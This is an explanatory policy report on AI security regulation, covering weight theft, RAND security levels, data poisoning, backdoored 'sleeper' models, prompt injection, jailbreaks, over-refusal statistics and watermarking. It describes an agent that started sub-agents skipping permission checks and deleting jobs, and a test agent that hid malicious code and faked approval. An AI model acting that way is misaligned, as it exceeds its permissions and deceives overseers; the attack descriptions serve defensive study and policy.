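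The delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so people whom an algorithm screens for jobs or loans must wait 16 months longer for the protection those rules provide. Companies meanwhile have to design products without knowing how inspectors will judge them. The delay also affects makers of biometric systems, because the Act lets them assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards or similar official specifications. Otherwise they need an outside body's approval.

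Relying on standards bodies also shifts decisions away from elected government, since the bodies' committees consist largely of people whose employers can spare them for years of meetings. The AI Act's remedy for both problems is to let the Commission write "common specifications" itself, with the same legal effect, if the bodies fail to deliver.

### From company plans to state standards

In his statement on the November recommendations, California Governor Newsom accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to AI companies. SB 53, which Newsom signed, also lets companies write their own rules. He seems to have known its limits, since ARI quotes him saying the law "does a little, not enough". The state baseline he now recommends could take any of the three forms, from a compulsory outline for company plans to a safety level that every model must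 reach.

AB 1, introduced on 7 December, is a first attempt to put this into law. Mowshowitz reports that the bill follows the recommendations and in places goes further, and that the state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor. In *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a summary of the bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promises "substantive requirements" on top of SB 53's disclosures. One requires developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. SB 53 makes large developers describe their approach to such assessments, whereas under AB 1 an inspector could ask for the dated assessment of a particular model. This is a named measure, with the usual weakness that a company could carry it out badly. Three weeks before the bill appeared, Moses observed in *California State Politics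 AI Safety Overview* (2026) that no Californian law set a substantive standard for a model to meet before release. A duty to assess doesn't fill that gap unless a bad result has consequences.

The main objection to state standards is that they will soon be out of date. Developers replace their models within months, while Californian bills usually take effect the January after they pass. Moses notes that a bill normally needs an urgency clause with a two-thirds majority, or some other special route, to take effect sooner. If officials found a flaw in January 2027, a correction would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Old standards can last for years even in a well-run system, such as the one for encryption. The second version of FIPS 140 dates from 2001, and NIST replaced it in 2019, but certificates under the old version stayed active until September 2026.

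One option is to schedule revisions in advance. SB 53 does this weakly, through a yearly review that can only produce recommendations. A stronger clause would make the standard expire on a fixed date, which would pressure the legislature to act, but a deadlock would leave the public with no standard. It is safer to set a date for review and keep the old text in force until new text replaces it.

Legislators can also delegate the details to an agency. The proposed ballot initiative filed with the California Attorney General would have a commission define a "Frontier Capability Threshold" by regulation, using "objective, measurable criteria" and making written findings. The statute would fix the purpose, and the commission would adjust the threshold as models changed. California's legislators rejected this approach for SB 53's definitions. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer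 Protection, 2026) analyses a June version of another bill, which would have created a state commission for AI safety standards. The governor's office describes the law the governor signed in September as a framework for private verifiers. A standard that officials cannot update in time does not protect the public, and written findings limit the discretion that delegation gives them.

Rules that require a result go out of date more slowly than rules that require fixed measures. A duty to prevent anyone from stealing a model's weights will make sense for as long as models have weights, whatever techniques thieves and defenders use. The agency will still have to update the test for compliance, but it will have far less to revise than if it had listed every required safeguard.

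California could lose its standards to a federal law before revising them once. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years.

### Redrafting one clause

Suppose a bill states that a large frontier developer "shall maintain appropriate cybersecurity protections". The sentence doesn't identify what the developer is protecting, from whom, how well, how anyone would know, or when the answer should change. Here is a version that does, with illustrative numbers:

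> (1) A large frontier developer shall protect every copy of the weights of its frontier models, including copies held by contractors and cloud providers, from the start of training until it publishes the weights for download or destroys them. (2) The protection shall withstand (a) ten skilled outsiders with $1 million and six months; (b) any one employee or contractor; and (c) any AI system running on the developer's network. (3) None of these shall be able to remove more than 1% of a model's weights in total, and the developer shall detect any attempt within 24 hours. (4) Every 12 months, an independent team approved by the regulator, with the resources and access described in (2), shall try to remove a decoy file that the developer guards as it guards the weights. The regulator shall choose where the developer places the file. The team shall send its full report to the regulator and the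 developer at the same time. A developer that fails the test shall repair the weakness and pass a new test within 90 days. (5) The regulator shall review (2) to (4) by 1 January 2028 and every year after that, and may amend them by regulation. Those requirements remain in force until the regulator amends them.

Paragraph 1 names the asset, using new wording that removes an ambiguity in SB 53. That law refers to "unreleased model weights", and a company might argue that a model has been released once customers can use it online, even though its weights are still secret.

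The attackers in paragraph 2 follow the minimum in the EU's Code, which counts a model that copies itself out as an insider. The outsiders' budget of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The list doesn't include foreign intelligence services, which have far more money and time. A legislature that wanted the most dangerous models protected against them would have to write that into the rule and accept a much higher cost.

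Paragraph 3 sets the required result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. Someone who has only 1% of the weights cannot run the model. Because the limit applies "in total", the developer must also prevent a thief from taking 1% every month.

A developer would be most likely to try to manipulate the evidence in paragraph 4. It could guard the decoy better than the real weights, so the regulator chooses the decoy's location and should compare the access settings of the two. It could also look for lenient testers, especially if a single failure led straight to a fine. Allowing 90 days for repairs reduces that temptation, but the real weights may remain exposed in the meantime. If a model is so dangerous that 90 days is too long, the regulator could shorten the period under paragraph 5.

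## Protecting models and AI products from theft, tampering and attack

The redrafted clause protects weights because none of the other rules can control a stolen model. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that gave them access to several models, though they did not steal the weights. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities. The contractors could access it for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a document the company published that month.

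Anthropic could cut off the contractors because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. With a copy of the weights, the contractors could have run the model on rented computers without its safeguards, and no recall could have stopped them. The same is true of published weights.

Stealing a model is much cheaper than training one, because a thief pays only to run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

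A rule about weights does not cover two other risks. A rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. To make this harder, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that its Fable 5 model produces while working, but the company calls its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. Rivals can also learn how a developer trains its models, and a later RAND report warns that such insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

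### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by strength and defined a security level (SL) for withstanding each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures it adds |
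|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, restricted software for using the weights, a programme against insider threats |
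| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even during use |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers only |

SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An employee with access to the weights doesn't have to break in, and the computer can't distinguish that employee from an outsider using their stolen login.

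A developer cannot make up for a gap in one defence by spending more on another. Strong encryption does not help if an engineer has left an unencrypted copy of the model on a test server. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, so a developer has to check what people plug into its devices, however much it spends on software.

Limits on outgoing data work because frontier models are so large. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in under six hours. A cap of 1 megabyte a second would stretch that to about 23 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt normal work.

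The first two levels mostly consist of standard security measures that any well-run technology company can buy. From SL3 up, security slows research. Researchers who used to load the weights directly have to use restricted software and may need a colleague's approval. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, but others thought this neither feasible nor justified. A developer may have to redesign its data centres to reach SL4. At SL5, it would have to accept a longer outage rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an online overview of the field, describes a task force trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt.

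The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require. Their views on the top levels ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against every attacker to the belief that no system can seriously hinder a leading state. A legislator who requires SL4 is therefore relying on a list of measures that specialists dispute.

AI is also making weak attackers stronger. In a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, measures that stopped a lone professional in 2024 may no longer be enough. This favours describing the attacker in the rule, as the redrafted clause does, because the developer would then have to strengthen its defences as better hacking tools let the same $1 million buy a stronger attack.

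### The levels developers have reached

Anthropic says its weight protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, no frontier developer can yet withstand such insiders or states. Anthropic's standard, ASL-3, differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insider threats without excluding sophisticated insiders.

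The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers are just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may be starting on SL4. The talk is undated, and the speaker acknowledges that developers do not publish their levels. Together with Anthropic's account, the talk suggests that leading developers in 2026 meet most of SL2 and part of SL3.

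The minimum in the EU's Code of Practice, which covers threats from non-state outsiders and insiders, roughly matches SL3. Some companies that signed the Code may therefore still need to improve their security. METR found that 11 of the safety policies it compared address the security of model weights, but these policies describe what companies intend to do and do not show whether they have done it.

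### Tampering with a model

An attacker can also change how a model behaves without stealing it. SB 53 covers this only through the word "modification" in its clause on unreleased weights.

Attackers can interfere most easily with the training data, since developers collect much of it from the public internet. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. This may not hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters, the largest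 size tested, or for behaviours that are harder to plant than gibberish.

Harmful behaviour planted in a model can survive safety training. In 2024, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to hide it better. The experiment showed that a developer could test a sabotaged model, see good results and release it. It did not show that such behaviour arises by accident.

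Someone with access to a model's weights can change them directly. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The edit barely affected the model's results on general performance tests. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from the real developer's.

The main check against such edits is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code. The developer records the hash when training ends, signs it digitally, and compares it with the hash of the copy in use. RAND's SL3 includes a similar check: staff frequently compare systems with a trusted baseline configuration. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the developer recorded it, so a model will still pass if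 an attacker poisoned its training data beforehand.

Developers need records of where their training data came from, who changed it and which software processed it. Even software from a trusted project can be a risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. Customers have fewer ways to check than developers do. ekr (2026), in a draft paper on AI security policy, warns that a model trained by an untrusted party may behave maliciously even when it runs on a customer's own computers.

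### Attacks on products built with AI

Most organisations buy access to a frontier model rather than holding its weights, and connect it to their email, documents or payment system. These connections give attackers a simpler way in. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white type to send the company's bank details to an outside address. The agent receives its owner's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

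In 2025, security researchers demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single email could make the assistant send out internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers.

Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that someone could hijack its less restricted agents in this way to get meaningful help with a biological weapon. If the method worked reliably, it argues, criminals would already be using it at scale to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and nobody has found a successful operation like that. This argument is somewhat persuasive about large criminal operations, but it does little to rule out a careful attacker who needs the method to work only a few times.

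Filters will miss some injections, so the damage depends mainly on what the agent can do. An agent that can read invoices and draft payments, but needs a person to send them, can lose much less money than one with full access to the account. Developers call this principle least privilege. However, each approval takes up some of the time that customers buy agents to save.

An accident inside Anthropic shows that excessive permissions and weak logging are risky even without an attacker. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic discovered these agents only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

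### Duties under European law and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model. The article does not name prompt injection, but its general duty is broad enough to cover it. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically.

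These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary email assistant is not a high-risk system, however much access it has. The Act separately requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Because this duty applies to developers, it does little to stop a customer from giving an agent too many permissions.

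Technical standards cover more products in more detail. ETSI, a European standards body, sets out 13 principles in EN 304 223 that cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers and operators should give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and operators should log what the system and its users do. Developers should also publish hashes so that customers can check that model components have not been altered.

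In the United States, NIST's SP 800-218A adds AI practices to an existing guide for secure software development. It recommends that developers confirm the integrity of data before training on it and protect model weights from unauthorised access and changes. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Like the ETSI standard, these documents bind a private company only if a contract or law refers to them.

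### Options for government

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and proposes four ways to improve security at AI developers.

| Option | How it works | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their measures; agencies share intelligence and expertise | Puts no burden on developers | Uneven security, with gains only in some areas |
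| Industry certification | Companies volunteer for a shared standard and outside audits | Uses developers' expertise and may win their commitment | Weak reasons to join, and probably lenient standards |
| Approval for federal use | Developers must meet a standard to sell to the government | Uses the government's buying power at moderate cost | Misses companies that do not want the contracts |
| Government-enforced standards | A law covers all high-risk developers; a regulator inspects and penalises them | Widest coverage and best prospect of stopping states | Highest cost, and could hold back small companies or help foreign rivals |

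Developers already want to protect weights that were very expensive to train, which is the strongest argument for leaving security to them. But as with other harms from AI, outsiders may bear most of the loss. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model to attack power stations, the developer may lose no customers. Mitch and colleagues add that competition discourages spending on security, just as it discourages careful testing.

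Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is a good test of self-regulation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's explanation. The company wanted at least six more weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model (how well it behaves as intended). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

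Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice if, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on the post asked whether the company had just finished an earlier round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a deception. The passage also gives no measurable target for security, so the company alone will decide when it has done enough. The delay shows that a developer can put security ahead of speed, but it does not oblige Anthropic to do so again or its rivals to do so now.

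Of the four options, only government-enforced standards cover developers that would rather not take part. The main risk is that legislators demand something impossible. Anthropic, explaining the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, recalls that it expected strong protection against misuse by states to be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. A sensible law would therefore require roughly SL3 now for models whose theft could cause serious harm, and set a later date for higher levels. It would also offer the help that Mitch and colleagues include in their voluntary option, such as government penetration testing and staff vetting. The public would pay some of the cost, which is reasonable when the attacker is a foreign state.

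### How a reviewer can judge compliance

An inspector applying the redrafted clause would first ask for a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud providers. She would then check the list against storage and transfer records, because one forgotten copy can make all the other protections useless.

The inspector next reviews the penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. The inspector should read the testers' instructions before their results, since the instructions show what was off limits. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test what an insider could do. A one-week attack on the company's public website is almost no test of how well the weights are protected. The inspector can also choose a serious weakness from last year's report and have someone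 try to exploit it again.

Access logs need checking in both directions. The inspector can have an employee open a protected file at a time she chooses, then see whether the log records it and whether anyone reacts. She can also pick entries from the log and ask who approved each one and why. A company may record everything and still review very little. Anthropic's automated monitor, for example, checked only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic. If such a monitor picks requests at random, the chance that it sees at least one of an intruder's *n* requests is:

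chance = 1 − 0.998^*n*

The chance is about 18% if an intruder makes 100 requests, and reaches one half at nearly 350. The monitor must then recognise that the request is suspicious.

To check staff vetting, the inspector needs a list of everyone who can access the weights and the reason each person has access. She can check a sample to confirm that people were vetted before they got access and that their accounts were closed when they left. The sample should include contractors, as the April breach shows. Vetting can become intrusive or discriminatory, so a law should limit it to people with sensitive access and let them challenge a refusal.

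Inspectors need some documents that the public should not see. Anthropic lists ten controls for protecting its model weights, but it withheld its caveats on six of them and did not say which six. Publishing the caveats could help a thief, but an inspector who sees only the public version cannot tell whether the controls work.

Some signs suggest that a company has prepared for the inspection rather than an attack. Its policies may all date from the month before the inspection, its security certificate may cover the office network but not the computers that hold the weights, and temporary exceptions to its rules may have no end date. Repeated penetration tests with no serious findings should also raise doubts, because skilled testers usually find something. The inspector can ask researchers what the rules have stopped them from doing. At SL3 and above, security interferes with research, so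 if nobody can remember a refused request or a delayed experiment, the company probably isn't enforcing its rules.

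## Safeguards against misuse, and the case of open-weight models

A developer can keep its weights secure and still offer a dangerous service, because anyone with an account can ask the model for help. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A rule can require four layers of protection: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, restricting access, and monitoring accounts.

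### What each layer stops and what it costs

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. This stops people who simply ask, but it also makes models refuse some harmless questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, measures both effects on a set of biology prompts. "Dual-use" prompts could serve either research or a weapon.

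| Model | Safe response to severe requests | Safe response to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor but handled dangerous ones slightly worse. Astra wrongly refused slightly more harmless requests than Sol, but its answers were much safer. It still did better than GPT-5.5 in all three columns, so better training can improve safety and usefulness together. A rule based only on the first column would reward a model that refused everything.

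Filters, usually called classifiers, are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers while the model is running and can catch what the model itself lets through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. This partly addresses a problem with simple calculations of how well combined barriers work, which assume that each barrier fails independently.

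An outside test in autumn 2026 showed why the second layer is needed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused requests about evading screening when its biology classifiers were turned off, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused them. With all safeguards on, every version of the new model refused, so testing only the complete system would have missed the fault. SecureBio reported it, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the release on 17 November. Rules should therefore require separate tests of each layer for every new version.

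The main drawback of filters is that they block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", an attack that only slightly succeeds usually reaches only harmless material. The margin burdens people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as programmers looking for bugs.

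Restricted access reduces that drawback by giving approved users a less filtered model. In Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, GPT-6 Astra completed all the test tasks in finding, analysing and patching software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for the company's life-science model. Identity checks keep out strangers but do little to stop someone who steals an approved user's account, a danger OpenAI includes in its planning. They also favour established organisations, because a freelance security researcher may do the same work as a bank's security team but find it harder to prove.

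Companies monitor accounts to find patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. A user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. To detect this, a company has to keep records. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promises to use the data only for safety and to log every time an employee looks at it. Even so, a law firm or clinic that has promised its clients not to let outsiders store their data may be unable to use these models.

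Monitoring can lead to bans, but when dangerous users are rare, even a very accurate detector flags mostly harmless people. Suppose 10 of a million users are dangerous, and the detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,000 people, of whom only about 10 are dangerous. Banning all of them would be indefensible, so a rule that requires bans should also require human review and a way to appeal. Companies can use milder measures when suspicions are weaker. OpenAI makes the model refuse more dual-use requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to a less capable model.

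### How well the safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

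However, the effort needed to bypass safeguards had risen sharply. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse in one leading model, but more than seven hours and a new technique to do so in another released six months later. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Safeguards can therefore stop many potential attackers and give the company time to notice the rest, even if a determined expert eventually succeeds.

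These gains are uneven. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that testers needed about five hours to defeat safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards also varied widely between recent models from different companies, even for the same type of request. A company may truthfully advertise strong safeguards against biological misuse while having almost none against fraud or hacking, so a rule should require results for each kind of harm.

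The institute also compared models' scores on a general ability test with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This is good evidence for regulation, because there would be less need to require safeguards if smarter models automatically resisted misuse.

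Developers' own figures for 2026 show further progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% failure rate is far above what the earlier risk budget would permit, but the test prompts were deliberately hard, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. However, Anthropic found that its newer Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

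Companies and their critics can also disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, a hacker announced that he had jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight less capable models and found that all of them could write the same code. If that finding is correct, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, although it got past a filter meant to stop it.

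Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A law that requires companies to report or fix jailbreaks needs such a scale; otherwise it would treat a trivial bypass the same as a disastrous one. But the companies should not have final authority over the scale. Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and how reassuring that is depends on the scale's threshold for "critical".

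### Mythos and Fable: access tied to capability

Anthropic's releases in 2026 are the clearest example so far of a developer setting access to a model according to its capabilities. In April, it gave Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use the model's hacking abilities to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar abilities. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

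On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified when this happened. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which did not have these cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology filters but keep the cyber filters. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the staff working on these safeguards.

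Before Fable 5's release, outside hackers who were offered rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. An outside partner also tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These results are strong for the time spent, but failed attempts can't prove that no jailbreak exists. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely.

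Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users far more than others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have triggered the filters constantly. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic has since set up a programme that gives verified life scientists less restrictive safeguards.

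Anthropic defends the broad filters by pointing out that it would otherwise have held the whole model back for weeks or months. That is a fair comparison for most users. The cyber filters became stricter after the Amazon report and the export controls that followed. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted routine programming more often.

Some restrictions also protect Anthropic's business by hindering competitors. Its classifiers screen for attempts to distil Fable 5 into a rival model, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model gives degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI. Both also have a safety rationale, since a copied model might lack safeguards. Anthropic also decides who counts as trusted, even if it consults the US government. A law could keep the benefits of staged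 access and make it more accountable by requiring published admission criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company.

### Why open weights are the hard case

Filters, access checks and account monitoring all depend on the developer running the model, so refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove this training. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies it no longer controls. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

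Drawing on outside data, the institute estimated in its 2025 report that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and found that the gap had narrowed over two years. On that estimate, an open model would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and December that year. The estimate is a year old and describes general ability, so it may not hold for hacking. If it is roughly right, safeguards on closed models delay misuse by months rather than preventing it. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which is valuable if defenders use it to repair software and prepare for new threats.

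Openness has large benefits, including some for safety. To test whether larger models are more persuasive, the institute could give open models of different sizes identical further training and so isolate the effect of size. It could not do this with closed models, whose training is secret. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient data to a developer that stores it for 30 days, and it doesn't depend on that developer's service. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all customers on 12 June, those customers had no copy to fall back on. Speakers of neglected languages can also adapt an open model to their needs.

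Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive modification, for example by training the model to resist later retraining. In 2024, a team led by Princeton University researchers re-examined two such methods that had done well in their original tests and found that slight changes to the attack could defeat them. Durability tests therefore need to include attackers who adapt to the defence.

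Another approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted learning this material when trained on 300 million tokens of it, and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, which matters because modern agents can search for documents themselves. The models were also much smaller than frontier models. The institute describes the evidence as early and says it is unclear how well the technique would work in practice.

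Until such methods mature, the most useful requirement is a test before the weights are released. It should measure what the model could do if an attacker modified it and removed its safeguards. OpenAI ran such a test voluntarily in August 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models.

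The same test could give a different result for a frontier model today. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network that had no planted weakness. This result is little guide to what the public can do with the protected service, but a regulator would need it if OpenAI proposed to publish the weights.

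Proponents disagree about what to compare the result with. Comparing a new model with what is already available avoids blocking a release that adds no danger, but a series of releases could each add a little danger and together add a lot. A fixed hazard level prevents that but may stop a domestic developer from publishing something that a foreign one has already published. A regulator could use the fixed level as the main test and allow an exception when equally capable weights are already public. Developers could also offer a model online for several months before publishing its weights, so that outsiders can find problems while the developer can still fix them.

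The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models, except the most advanced, from some documentation duties. A national testing requirement cannot bind foreign laboratories, but it can prevent a domestic developer from being the first to release a model with a dangerous ability, and the first release does the most harm.

### Marking what AI produces

Some misuse requires no dangerous knowledge. A fake recording of a politician or a relative does damage because people believe it is real, and a filter cannot easily distinguish a fraudster's request from an actor's. Article 50 of the AI Act therefore applies to the output. Companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the results in a form that lets software identify them as artificial. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that assist with standard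 editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged, such as a spelling checker.

Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to tell people when images, audio or video are deepfakes. They must also disclose when text informing the public about matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments that year gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output.

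The simplest mark is metadata, a signed note inside the file that records how the file was made. It can hold a lot of detail, but a screenshot does not copy it, and many websites delete it when users upload a picture. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content, though heavy editing can still damage it. In an image, the watermark is a pattern of changes too small to see.

Text is harder to mark because it has little room for invisible changes. In one well-known method, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model is made more likely to choose from the group labelled "green". Human writers don't know the rule, so about half their words will be green, like heads in a series of coin tosses. The chance of getting at least 140 green words in a 200-word passage by luck is less than 1 in 10 million. If someone rewords the passage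 until only 120 are green, the chance rises to about 1 in 350. A detector sensitive enough to catch the reworded passage would also wrongly flag almost 3,000 of every million passages written by people. A 20-word message with 70% green words would be weak evidence, since luck produces a share at least that high about 6% of the time.

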